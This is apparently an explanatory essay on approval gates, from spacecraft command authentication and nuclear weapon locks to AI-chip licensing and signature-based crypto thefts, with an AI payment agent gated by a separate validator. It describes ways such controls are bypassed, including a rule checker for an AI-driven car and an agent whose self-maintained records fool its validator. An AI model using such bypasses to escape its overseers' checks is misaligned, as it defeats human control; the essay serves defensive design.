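The valve's controller stores the number of the last command it accepted. It obeys a new command only if the authenticator is valid and the command's number exceeds the stored one by no more than a fixed amount, called the window. If the stored number is 117 and the window is 10, the controller obeys only commands numbered 118 through 127 that have a valid authenticator.

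| What arrives | Response | Stored number afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Command 118 | Obeys | 118 |
| A recorded copy of 118 | Rejects: the number isn't higher | 118 |
| The copy, renumbered 119 | Rejects: the authenticator doesn't match | 118 |
| Command 121, after 119 and 120 got lost | Obeys: 3 ahead | 121 |
| Command 119, arriving late | Rejects: the number isn't higher | 121 |
| Command 140 | Rejects: 19 ahead | 121 |

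The late command 119 was genuine, so this rejection is a false alarm. CCSDS warns of the same problem when operators send two types of command on one stream and the ground retransmits only one type after a failure. Command 140 was genuine too, but the upper limit is useful because a single mistaken command near the top of the counter's range would otherwise leave no higher numbers for later commands. The *spacedls 0.4.0* software library (Docs.rs) has separate error messages for a number that is too low and one beyond the window.

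The controller must update its stored number only after both checks succeed. Otherwise an attacker could send a forged command numbered 128, and the controller would reject the forgery and then the next ten genuine commands.

### A shared-key code or a signature

A message authentication code (MAC) uses one secret key shared by the validator and the device. It is quick to compute and short, at 16 bytes in the basic mode for spacecraft commands. An Ed25519 signature takes up all 64 bytes that the space standard allows for an authenticator, and a post-quantum ML-DSA signature is far too long. On a small controller, checking a signature can also take hundreds of times longer than checking a MAC. The delay matters for a motor that receives commands every few milliseconds, but hardly matters for a valve that moves twice a day.

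The bigger difference is that an attacker who steals a shared key from valve 7's controller can forge commands for that valve and every other valve with the same key. A signature is therefore better for a device that an adversary might take apart. Shared keys suit satellites, which few people can open after launch. They also need only a modest change to withstand quantum computers, which CCSDS made by doubling the recommended length from 128 to 256 bits.

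### Spacecraft that must not lock out their owners

Commands to a spacecraft usually pass through a ground station, which may be remote, have few or no staff, and belong to another agency. Under the CCSDS standard, only mission control and the spacecraft hold the keys, so the station can fail to forward a command but can't create a valid one. The standard doesn't separate a proposer from a validator within mission control. An agent that planned manoeuvres there would be gated only if another machine held the key.

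An attacker with a transmitter could try to guess the code. CCSDS assumes 64 attempts per second for 48 hours, the longest it expects a key to stay in use. Those 11,059,200 attempts would give the attacker about a 1 in 388 chance of guessing a 32-bit code. CCSDS wanted a forged command to be no more likely than a radio error that slips past the spacecraft's error checks, which requires a code of 78 to 118 bits, depending on link quality. It rounded this up to 128 bits.

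A cash machine can use a short code because it blocks the card after a few wrong attempts. CCSDS rejects this approach for spacecraft because an attacker could send invalid commands until the spacecraft stopped accepting any, and the owners couldn't physically reach it to reset it.

Owners can also lose control by accident. If a spacecraft tumbles or its transmitter fails, mission control has to send commands without receiving any reply, and the two counters may drift too far apart. A random number from the spacecraft wouldn't help, because nobody could receive it. Radiation or a malfunction may also corrupt the stored keys. For these cases, CCSDS recommends a recovery channel with separate keys and a separate counter in memory that nothing can erase. Operators use it only as a last resort, to repair the normal channel. Commands on it still need an authenticator, so outsiders can't use it.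 But nobody can revoke the recovery keys, so if they leak, the spacecraft stays exposed for the rest of its life.

Spaceflight projects often ask for a simpler fallback, a "clear mode" that bypasses the security functions. CCSDS advises against it but accepts that civilian operators may worry more about losing their spacecraft than about an intruder. An on-board fault detector may switch the mode on automatically, so an attacker who could cause the fault could also turn on clear mode. Until someone switches it off, anyone with a suitable transmitter can command the spacecraft.

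Many older, commercial and small-satellite missions send spacecraft commands with neither encryption nor authentication, according to *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), an individual's IETF draft proposing another protocol.

### An AI system behind a rule checker

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems that control machines. In its self-driving car example, the AI system has no direct connection to the steering or brakes. It sends each command to a controller, which checks it against fixed rules. The controller can replace a dangerous steering command with a safe one, because refusing the command could leave a moving car without steering.

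The controller sits physically between the AI system and the car, so individual commands don't need a signature. Signatures protect the rules and the checking software, and the signing machines stay offline and switched off between uses.

Wang and colleagues describe their design as provably safe even against an AI system with unlimited intelligence. The proof assumes that people can write adequate rules and that the AI system attacks only through software and networks. Someone who opened the car and wired the steering motor to another computer would bypass the controller.

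### When the adversary holds the device

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon. Its designers had to assume that an adversary might hold the weapon. Around 1960, American inspectors at an allied air base found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of an aircraft loaded with usable nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

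Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, gives distrust of allies as the original motive for permissive action links (PALs). According to *nsam 160*, President Kennedy ordered them in a memorandum of 6 June 1962, "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO". The armed forces had resisted PALs, partly because a lock might stop a weapon from working when its use was ordered.

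How current PALs work is secret, but a declassified 1961 memo by Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory describes a prototype. A decoder deep inside the weapon interrupts the arming circuits until it receives the right signal through a cable. To bypass it, someone would have to take the weapon apart and reassemble it.

A lock of this kind compares the code with a stored value and closes a switch if they match. The device already contains everything it needs except that one connection, so anyone who reaches the switch can bridge it with a wire, without the code. A longer code or better cryptography doesn't prevent this.

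In another kind of design, the code supplies information that the device needs to work. Suppose a pump has 17 possible settings and runs only at setting 11. Its controller stores 13, the code is 15, and the controller adds them modulo 17 to get 11. This is the two-share key split described earlier, with the device holding one share. A thief who opens the controller finds only the 13, which is consistent with all 17 settings. Bridging a switch would not start the pump, because the controller would still lack the other number.

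This works only if the thief can't find the number another way. The thief can try all 17 settings. An engineer might calculate the right one from the motor's design, and anyone who measures the pump during one authorised run will know it from then on. Recent PAL codes have only 6 or 12 digits, and a computer that tests a million a second can try every 12-digit code in under 12 days. If the thief can copy the stored data and recognise a correct result, the device also needs a longer secret in hardware that is hard to read.

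Bellovin offers two hypotheses about how real PALs work. In one, the code operates switches in the high-voltage circuit, and a tamper-resistant skin keeps intruders away from them. In the other, the weapon stores its timing data or parts of its program in encrypted form, and the code decrypts them. Several sources contain hints of the switches. He found no published evidence for encrypted timing, and he doubts that a weapon has enough adjustable timing to make the method work.

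If the switch hypothesis is right, resistance to bypass comes mainly from the skin. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in their 1987 book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* that a bypass attempt on the newer types, or too many wrong codes, would disable the weapon. They reported a belief that even somebody with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't set one off without the code. No public test confirms this. Disabling the device after wrong codes is acceptable for a weapon, though not for a spacecraft, because the weapon's owners would rather lose a stolen weapon than let the thief use it.

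Weapons also have a separate signal that prevents accidental detonation. Its pattern isn't secret, because it only has to be very unlikely to come from a fire or a short circuit. Spacecraft links also handle accidents and attacks separately. They use a checksum to catch radio noise and an authenticator to stop an attacker, who could easily compute a new checksum.

Bellovin advises computer security engineers to find the one path that every use of a system must take and block it. He adds that the vital secret must not be inside the lock, where someone could extract it by taking the lock apart.

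Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the unlock code for those missiles was eight zeros until 1977 because the Air Force's Strategic Air Command feared it would not have the codes when it needed them. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair's account confuses PALs with "use control systems", which restrict launching a missile rather than arming its warhead. But Bellovin's own talk two months later also gives the launch code as eight zeros. If that is right, the code gave no protection against the crews who knew it, although the other launch rules still applied.

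### TRITON and the key in the wrong position

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety controller is a separate computer that shuts a process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. These were Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric, which have a physical key switch on the front. The controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is set to "program" but not when it is set to "run".

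The key was in the program position when the intruders took over an engineering workstation and used it to send their own code to the controllers. The malware became known as TRITON. The protocol for sending programs didn't require an authenticator, so the controllers accepted code from the intruders as they would from the plant's engineers. According to FireEye, the security firm that published the first analysis in December 2017, the attack was discovered because the redundant processors in some controllers failed a check on their program code and shut the process down.

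The key switch could have stopped intruders on the network, who can't turn a metal key, but turning it authorises every change by anyone until somebody turns it back. An authenticator on each new program would have limited approval to that program, provided the signing key wasn't on the workstation the intruders controlled.

Turning the key back after the attack might not have helped. Later analyses found that the malware was designed to give the intruders access to the controller's memory in any key position. The controller's software enforced the switch position, so an intruder who altered that software could bypass the switch. Schneider Electric advised its customers to leave the key in the program position only while changing the program, and to display an alarm whenever the key was in that position.

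### AI chips that need a licence

A government that restricts exports of AI chips has little control over a chip after its sale. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a signed licence is regularly renewed. The owner, who might be a government with a good laboratory, would have physical possession of the chip and could try to bypass this check.

In offline licensing, a regulator or the chip's maker holds the signing key, and the chip holds the public key. A licence specifies the chip and the amount of use allowed, and includes a counter or random number so the owner can't reuse it. The chip measures its own use and stops when the allowance runs out. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can deliver the licence as a file.

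James Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that some existing chips could get a basic version through a firmware update. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip. The chip needs three common features, and each blocks an obvious way round:

- It accepts only signed firmware, so the owner can't install a version without the licence check.
- It refuses older versions, so the owner can't go back to one from before the check existed.
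- It has protected permanent memory, so the owner can't reset the record of used licences.

Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could still defeat this version but thought they might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

In 2025, Petrie and three colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would add a separate processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor what the accelerator is doing. An ordinary licence allows any work up to its limit, whereas this processor could enforce rules about the work itself, which its owners could update later.

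Petrie's embedded off-switches, also from 2025, would put thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block generates a random number, checks the signature on a licence containing that number, and disables its part of the circuit if the check fails. An attacker who disabled one block would still face the rest. Each check still only closes a switch, so repeating it thousands of times makes a bypass harder but does not rule one out.

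Chip designers have also tried making the code supply missing information. In logic locking, a chip computes correct results only when it receives the right key bits. In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed that an attacker with the circuit plan and one working chip could recover the key for most of the locked circuits they tested, by choosing inputs whose outputs ruled out wrong keys. Later schemes resist that attack, but researchers have found other attacks.

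As of 2026, no commercial AI accelerator is publicly known to use any of the three licensing designs. Some other chips do unlock features with a signed licence. Intel has sold server processors with functions that customers could activate later for a fee, though these processors kept working if the customer didn't pay.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, objects to the whole idea. In an August 2025 post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that let the government recover users' keys. Each message had to include a field for this, and a 16-bit checksum was meant to stop users from faking it. In 1994, Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour on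 average.

Supporters of licensing can reply that this was a flaw in one design, which a longer authenticator would have fixed. A licensed chip can also have a published design and contain no secret that would let a thief sign licences. Several organisations could share the signing key, so that stealing one share wouldn't be enough. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden back doors, but it doesn't settle who should be able to switch off a foreign customer's data centre. That worry already affects sales. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and the company denied that there were any.

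Longer licences make owners less dependent on the licensing office but weaken the control. If licences last 30 days and owners renew them after 15, a data centre can survive a 15-day failure at the office, but a smuggled chip can run for up to 30 days after its last renewal. With one-day licences, a smuggled chip stops working within a day of its last renewal, but a weekend outage at the office also stops every honest owner's chips.

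Disturbing a device's power supply at the right moment can also make it skip a check. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues used such a voltage glitch to run their own code on the security processor in AMD's server chips. Thousands of independent off-switches would make this harder, because one well-timed glitch is unlikely to affect all of them. Researchers would need to build and attack the design before anyone could estimate the cost of defeating it.

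A restriction can fail without any attack on the hardware. In 2021, NVIDIA limited how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented users from removing the limit. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations.

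## Whether the approval covers what actually happens

A valid signature on a payment order shows that someone used the validator's key on it. It doesn't show that the validator agreed to this exact payment or that the payment was right, though people often assume both. These are three separate questions, and a gate can fail on any of them.

Whether the right party approved a payment depends on who can use the validator's key. Even the right party may not have approved that exact payment, depending on what the signature covers and what information the validator had when it signed. A signature also cannot show whether the payment was right, since that depends on facts such as whether the supplier delivered the goods. In three large thefts in 2025 and 2026, the attackers apparently stole no keys, and the transfers carried valid signatures.

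### Tying a signature to one payment

In the invoice example, the validator signs a hash of the payment, which binds the approval to that payment. This works only if the validator and the bank each hash the payment in the same fixed format. The bank can't rely on a hash from the agent, because the agent could attach the hash and signature of an approved payment to a different one.

The signature protects only what the signed text contains. Suppose the validator approves a payment of 5,000 euros to a supplier for invoice 12, to be made by Friday.

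- If the text omits the recipient, the agent can pay the 5,000 euros to anyone.
- If it omits the currency, the agent can pay 5,000 Kuwaiti dinars, each worth more than two euros.
- If it omits the expiry, the agent can keep the approval and use it next month, after the company has found out that the invoice was false.

The format must also be canonical, meaning that each payment has exactly one written form and no two payments share a form. Suppose the validator joins the invoice number, 12, to the amount, 5000, and signs 125000. Invoice 1 for 25,000 euros produces the same text, so the signature fits that payment too, even though no field is missing and the hash function works. Writing the length before each field solves this. The approved payment becomes 2:12 4:5000, and the other 1:1 5:25000.

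If the validator writes the amount as 5000 and the bank writes it as 5000.00, the digests differ and the bank rejects a genuine payment. The bank could avoid this by hashing the agent's text as it arrives and accepting any reasonable format, but an order could then contain the amount twice, first as 5,000 and then as 50,000. If the validator's program reads the first amount and the bank's reads the last, both hash the same text, the signature is valid, and the bank pays 50,000 euros. Refusing any order that isn't exactly in the canonical form is safer.

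### Between the approval and the payment

An approval reflects the information the validator had when it signed. Suppose it approves an invoice on Monday, the company returns the goods on Wednesday, and the agent submits the payment order on Thursday. The bank makes exactly the payment the validator approved, but the validator would no longer approve it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

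Two approvals can also be sensible separately but not together. If the account holds 8,000 euros and two invoices for 5,000 each arrive, the validator may see a balance of 8,000 each time and approve both. To avoid this, the validator has to subtract what it has already approved, or the bank has to check the balance again when it pays.

A short expiry time narrows the gap between approval and payment, but an approval that lasts an hour is useless if the bank processes payments overnight. The bank could instead ask the validator again just before paying, which leaves almost no gap but requires the validator to be online both times.

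### Bybit: the screen showed a different transaction

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.4 billion in ether and related tokens from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The funds were in a multisignature wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that acts only when enough of its owners have signed. Bybit's signers prepared transactions on a website run by Safe, the wallet's developer, and signed them with separate hardware devices.

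The signers saw a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, with the correct address. But the attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the code of Safe's website so that, for Bybit's wallet, it displayed that transfer while sending a different transaction to the signing devices. The devices didn't translate the transaction into words that would have revealed the difference.

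The transaction Bybit signed made the wallet run the attackers' program with the wallet's own permissions. That program changed one stored value, the address of the code that the wallet runs, and moved no ether. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' code, and they emptied it without any more signatures from Bybit.

The cryptographic binding worked, since Ethereum executed exactly what the signatures covered. But nothing tied the transaction shown on the screen to the digest the device signed. More signers would have added little protection if they had all looked at the same altered website.

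### Drift: signatures kept for later

Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled its administrative powers, and two members' approvals were enough to use them. On 1 April 2026, an attacker took over those powers and drained about 280 million dollars.

A Solana transaction normally includes the hash of a recent block and becomes invalid when that hash expires, after about 60 to 90 seconds according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). That is too short for a group whose members sign at different times of day. Solana therefore also offers the durable nonce, a value from a special account on the blockchain that the transaction includes in place of the hash. The transaction stays valid until that value changes, which may take weeks.

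BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security firm, found that the attacker had prepared for weeks and got two council members to sign harmful governance transactions. The attacker kept the signed transactions and submitted them on 1 April. In an announcement that day, which Garcia (2026) quotes in Fortune, Drift blamed "a novel attack involving durable nonces" for the takeover of the council's powers.

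It is less certain what the council members saw, since the quoted announcement doesn't describe it. BlockSec mentions phishing or misleading requests. BlockEden.xyz claims that the members thought they were signing routine administrative transactions. BlockEden.xyz also describes the stored transactions as transfers, which fits Drift's account of a takeover less well.

If the signers were misled, Drift resembles Bybit with a delay added. The delay helped the attacker, who didn't have to get both signatures within about a minute and could wait for a good moment. No money moved when the signers approved, so they had no immediate reason to recheck what they had signed.

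### Liquid: valid signatures for worthless coins

Liquid is a separate blockchain for moving bitcoin. Users deposit bitcoin with the Liquid Federation and receive the same amount of a token, L-BTC. They destroy ("burn") L-BTC to get bitcoin back. Fifteen companies each keep one key in a hardware signing device, and any 11 of them can release the bitcoin. On 6 September 2026, they released 3,996 bitcoin, worth about 320 million dollars, in exchange for tokens that had no bitcoin behind them.

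Ordinary users withdraw through an approved partner, in this case the trading platform SideSwap. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026), SideSwap said it had received 4,000 L-BTC and burned them under a valid authorisation, after which the federation paid the customer.

According to *Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026), the signing devices check that the bitcoin is going to an approved destination and that someone has burned a matching amount of L-BTC. Both conditions were met. The devices didn't check whether the L-BTC should have existed, because they relied on Liquid's own software, Elements, to accept only valid coins.

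Liquid hides transaction amounts with commitments like Pedersen's, which mix a random number into each value. Anyone can still check that the hidden inputs and outputs balance. But a transaction with a hidden output of −4,000 could also create an output of +4,000 out of nothing and still balance. Each output therefore needs a range proof, which shows that the hidden amount isn't negative. These proofs take time to check, so Elements kept a list of those it had already checked.

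CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* attributes the theft to the labels on that list. Their format was ambiguous, so two different checks could have the same label. The attacker first sent transactions that put suitable entries on the list, then a transaction that created L-BTC from nothing. Elements found the label for that last transaction's check on the list and reused the earlier result. Halborn, another security firm, gives a slightly different explanation, that the label didn't properly include the type of asset and the conditions for spending it. In both accounts, the flaw is the same kind as in the invoice example, where one approval fits two payments.

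The false coins appeared at 13:53 UTC, and according to TRM Labs, the federation paid for them 36 minutes later. Protos found exactly 11 valid signatures on each of the 83 inputs to the payment. Over the next two and a half hours, the federation signed two more batches of small withdrawals, although 95% of its bitcoin was already gone.

Liquid published an incident report later that month. According to The Block's summary in *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026), the report traces the theft to the stored range-proof checks and states that nobody hacked the network's operators or compromised a key. Blockstream, which develops Elements, reached the same conclusion about the cause in an assessment of 25 September, summarised in Singh's *Who is Adam Back, the Bitcoin pioneer behind Blockstream and Liquid?* (2026).

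The attackers called themselves "whitehats", people who look for flaws to report them. They returned 3,400 bitcoin the next day but kept about 600 and asked for a 10% reward, which Blockstream refused to pay. Crypto Valley Journal's *Adam Back's Blockstream fights for USD 50 million after Liquid hack* (2026) reports the missing amount as 598 bitcoin according to a former Blockstream executive and 602 according to the company. Blockstream had replaced the missing bitcoin by 3 November. COINTURK's *Liquid saldırganları 82 gün sonra 10 BTC’yi CoinJoin’a taşıdı* reports that on 28 November, for the first time since September, the attackers moved the bitcoin they had kept, and put 10 bitcoin through transactions that mix many users' coins.

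### What would have stopped these thefts

The table gives a judgement on whether each remedy would have stopped the theft, if the signers or the effector had used it properly.

| Remedy | Bybit | Drift | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate device that translates the transaction into words | Yes | Probably | No |
| Simulation on a separate machine | Yes | Probably | No |
| Validator's own view of the facts | Only if it could read the transaction | Only if it could read the transaction | Yes |
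| Limit on the amount | No | Unclear | Yes, or at least slowed it |
| Short expiry | No | Probably | No |
| Delay before the effect | Probably | Probably | Probably |

**Separate display.** A device that translated the raw transaction itself would have shown Bybit's signers that their wallet was about to run an unknown program. The translation must not come from the website that prepared the transaction. The device also has to be able to decode the transaction, and new kinds appear all the time. When it can show only raw data, the signer should refuse, which will sometimes block legitimate business. At Liquid, even an accurate display would have shown a withdrawal that looked ordinary.

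A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and lists what changes. Simulating the Bybit transaction would have shown that no ether moved and that the wallet's code address changed, which should alarm even a signer who can't read the instruction. A simulation shows what the transaction would do if it ran now, so it is less reliable for one that may run weeks later. At Liquid, a simulation using the same version of Elements would have accepted the false coins.

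**The validator's own view of the facts.** Liquid provides unusually direct evidence for this remedy. Gizmodo (2026) reports that some nodes were apparently running official versions of the software without the new bug. They rejected the false coins and stopped at the previous block, while the nodes that handled the withdrawal ran the flawed version. One of the nodes that stopped belonged to mempool.space, which monitors the network, but it had no power to block the payment. If the signing devices had required such a node to agree, the bitcoin would have stayed where it was. Genuine withdrawals would then also stop whenever two versions disagreed, which seems a reasonable price when 320 million dollars is at stake. (Shared software is a wider problem for thresholds, since it can make every signer wrong at once.)

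A second set of figures may not be an independent check. After the theft, Blockstream's public website still showed Liquid as fully backed. Sawinyh explains that 18,356.88 bitcoin deposited, minus 18,149.60 withdrawn and 10.03 burned, left 197.25 L-BTC, while the federation held 197.47 bitcoin. Every withdrawal, genuine or false, reduces both totals by the same amount, so comparing them could never reveal that someone had withdrawn bitcoin with false coins. The mempool.space node had stopped before the false coins appeared and still showed 4,205 L-BTC, close to what honest users held.

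**Limits on amount and rate.** A rule requiring further review before the federation releases more than 100 bitcoin in a day would have held up a request for 3,996, provided the check came before signing. Sawinyh argues that pausing for oversized batches would have saved nothing, because a single transaction did the damage, and that is true of a check made after payment. Under such a rule, the attacker could have asked for 100 bitcoin a day for 40 days. A slow theft is harder to notice than a sudden drop in the reserve, though the stopped nodes would still have been a warning.

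Limits on transfer amounts wouldn't have helped Bybit, because the transaction its signers approved moved no funds. Changes to the wallet's own rules need a separate, stricter procedure. The same applies to Drift, where a withdrawal limit would have been useless if the council could have removed it immediately.

When SideSwap reopened withdrawals in October, it paid customers from its own wallet, according to *Liquid saldırı sonrası Bitcoin açığını kapattı*, a Turkish news report. Because SideSwap refills the wallet by hand, a false order can take only what is in it, though customers have to wait in a queue when it runs low.

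**Expiry and delay.** An expiry time keeps an approval from being used too late, and a delay keeps it from taking effect too soon. An approval for a large change can sensibly include both, such as "not before tomorrow and not after Friday". With Solana's normal expiry, Drift's attacker would have had to obtain two signatures and use them within about 90 seconds.

A delay helps only if somebody is watching and can cancel the action. At Bybit, the signers expected a transfer to arrive, so its absence would probably have prompted questions before a one-day delay on code changes ran out. Safeheron's *The $300M Lost Post-Mortem* claims that Drift had set its own delay to zero before the attack and that keeping the delay would very likely have interrupted the theft. Safeheron is a security company with a commercial interest in selling better approval systems, and Drift's announcement doesn't mention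 a delay. If the claim is right, the delay itself needed protection, because the people it was meant to slow down could remove it.

Liquid already required a three-day wait to change its list of approved destinations, but the false withdrawal went through in minutes. The first public warning came almost four hours after the payment. The missing bitcoin prompted that warning, so it might not have come if the payment had been delayed. But the nodes had disagreed since 13:53, so a one-day delay would probably have given someone time to investigate.

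### Facts that the proposer can't write

A validator may have access to the right facts but still rely on the proposer's version. In March 2026, Litecoin's developers found that someone had withdrawn about 85,034 litecoin from the part of the network that hides amounts. The *Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem* explains that a block could include a false description of the coin it spent. Nodes didn't fully compare the description with the actual coin, so someone could use a small coin to make a much larger withdrawal.

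The validator in the invoice example could make the same mistake. It compares each order with the company's purchase records. Suppose the agent also maintains those records and believes a fraudulent invoice for 5,000 euros' worth of printer paper. The agent records the purchase, then writes the payment order. The order matches the records, so the validator signs. The attacker gets the money by fooling only the agent, even though stealing the keys would still require access to both machines. A validator that gets all its information from the proposer has no independent way to tell whether the proposer has been fooled.

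The comparison is useful only if at least one side comes from a source the agent can't change, such as a delivery receipt from the warehouse. The account number could come from an employee who called the supplier using the phone number in the original contract. A copy of the warehouse's records that the agent includes in its request doesn't count, even if the original records are accurate, because the agent can change the copy.

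Even a validator without outside information can track what it has signed, so it can enforce a spending limit. With a limit of 10,000 euros a day, it would still approve the fraudulent 5,000-euro invoice, but it would refuse one for 50,000.

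## How many shares to require, and how separate their holders are

A single validator may accept a false invoice or lose its key, so a company may want several. It then has to decide how many must approve each payment. Requiring more approvals makes theft harder but also makes honest payments more likely to get stuck.

### The chances of theft and lock-out

Suppose n holders have one share each, and any k of them can sign. A thief needs at least k shares. If the thief has the same chance p of getting each share, and success with one holder doesn't affect the others, the chance of theft is

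P(theft) = the sum of C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n, so each term is the chance that the thief gets exactly i shares.

The owners are locked out when more than n − k shares are missing. If each holder has a chance q of losing their share, the chance of a lock-out is

P(lock-out) = the sum of C(n, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n − i) for i from n − k + 1 to n

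Suppose, for illustration, that each share has a 5% chance of theft and a 2% chance of loss over some period. Nobody has good statistics for such events. With a 2-of-3 threshold, the chance that a thief gets exactly two shares is 3 · 0.05² · 0.95, or 0.7125%. The chance of getting all three is 0.0125%, so the chance of getting enough shares to meet the threshold is about 0.73%.

| Threshold | Theft | Lock-out |
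|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 2% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

Theft and lock-out are both less likely with a 2-of-3 threshold than with a single key. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 makes theft 58 times less likely and lock-out about 50 times more likely. With these figures, the change is worth making only if a theft would cost more than about eight times as much as a lock-out. A company that can find two more holders does better with 3-of-5, which makes both theft and lock-out less likely than 2-of-3 does.

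The formulas don't suit a gate because they treat all holders alike, whereas the test with the unplugged validator assumes that the agent is already hostile. If the agent and two validators share a 2-of-3 key, the agent needs only one validator's share. Compared with a single validator whose share is mandatory, two validators prevent some lock-outs but raise the chance that at least one is compromised from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

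The company can avoid this by requiring both the agent's share and approval from any two of three validators. The chance of theft by a hostile agent is then 0.73%, and the chance that missing validators block payments is 0.12%.

### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held an online election using Helios, a voting system that encrypts each vote. Three trustees each held a key, and counting the votes required all three keys. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that requiring all three prevented any two trustees from colluding to read the votes. One trustee then permanently lost their key, so nobody could decrypt the result.

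The association immediately started a new election. According to heise online's *WTF*, it lowered the requirement to two of three keys and introduced a written procedure for handling them, and the trustee resigned.

In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira had already called this kind of arrangement more fragile than a single key, because losing any one of the keys stops the count. They describe a simple remedy in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, and any two trustees together have all three.

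That remedy, like the association's new 2-of-3 rule, also lets any two trustees read the votes, which the association had wanted to prevent. Its original preference for secrecy was reasonable, because it could repeat a lost election but couldn't make exposed votes secret again. But with a fourth trustee and a threshold of three, the election would have survived the lost key, and no two trustees could have read the votes. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested 3-of-5, which would survive two lost keys.

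Fear of a lock-out can also lead people to weaken a threshold without saying so. Benaloh and colleagues point out that people tend to blame the organiser when a volunteer trustee loses a key, which gives the organiser a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the election administrator controlled the safes that held the trustees' devices. Although the system already used a threshold, the organisers also exported the keys to thumb drives in case the devices failed, and put the drives in the same safe. Anyone who could open that safe could get the keys without the trustees' agreement.

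### One event that reaches every holder

The formulas above assume that holders fail independently. Engineers call an event that defeats several supposedly independent parts a common-cause failure. If there is a chance c of one event that compromises every holder, the chance of theft becomes

c + (1 − c) · P(theft)

With a shared risk c of 1%, the chance of theft rises from 0.73% to 1.7% for 2-of-3, and from 0.0125% to 1.0% for 3-of-3. Requiring the third share now cuts the risk by less than half, whereas without the shared risk it made theft 58 times less likely. Adding more holders can't bring the chance of theft below 1% if the same event still reaches all of them. Reducing the shared risk to 0.1% would lower the 2-of-3 figure to 0.82%, which is better than 3-of-3 with the original shared risk.

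Even if no single event compromises several holders at once, an attacker who succeeds against one can try the same trick on the next. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each of two keys independently, the chance of getting both is 0.25%. If getting the first key raises the chance of getting the second to 50%, the chance of getting both rises to 2.5%.

A shared cause of failure can also lock out owners who still have all their keys. In 2017, hundreds of multisignature wallets on Ethereum relied on one program, a library published by the software company Parity. The library needed to be set up like an ordinary wallet, but nobody had done so. On 6 November, a user called devops199 set it up, became its owner, and destroyed it. Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017) quotes Parity's count of 587 blocked wallets containing 513,774 ether, then worth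 about $170 million.

The wallets' owners still had their keys, but any number of valid signatures would have been useless because the program that acted on them no longer existed. The user claimed it was an accident, but one of the affected owners thought it was deliberate. Someone had reported the flaw in August, and Parity had taken the proposed fix to be a "convenience enhancement" to include in a later update. In March 2019, *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency* (Wieczner, 2019) reported that the money was still frozen.

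### Ronin: four of the nine keys in one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the games company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. A bridge connecting it to Ethereum held users' money there and released it when five of nine validator computers signed a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-pegged digital currency from the bridge.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the attackers needed five signatures. According to The Block, they gained access by sending a Sky Mavis engineer a job offer in a document that contained spyware.

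Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that in November 2021 Sky Mavis had more traffic than it could handle and asked Axie DAO, an organisation that ran another validator, for help. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission, so the attackers could still use it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to get Axie DAO's signature.

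If each of nine separate operators had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing five keys would be about 1 in 30,000. If one company holds four of the keys, a thief must compromise that company and any one of the other five operators, and the chance rises to 1.1%. With the forgotten permission, compromising the company alone is enough, so the chance is 5%, the same as for a single key.

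Ronin had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were slow to catch up with the blockchain. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. Withdrawals then stop whenever two or more validators are unavailable, which would happen 1.3% of the time if each were unavailable 2% of the time.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. In *Back to Building* (2022), Sky Mavis admits that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and says that its new bridge won't allow them unless a human is involved.

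### KelpDAO: one verifier where several were possible

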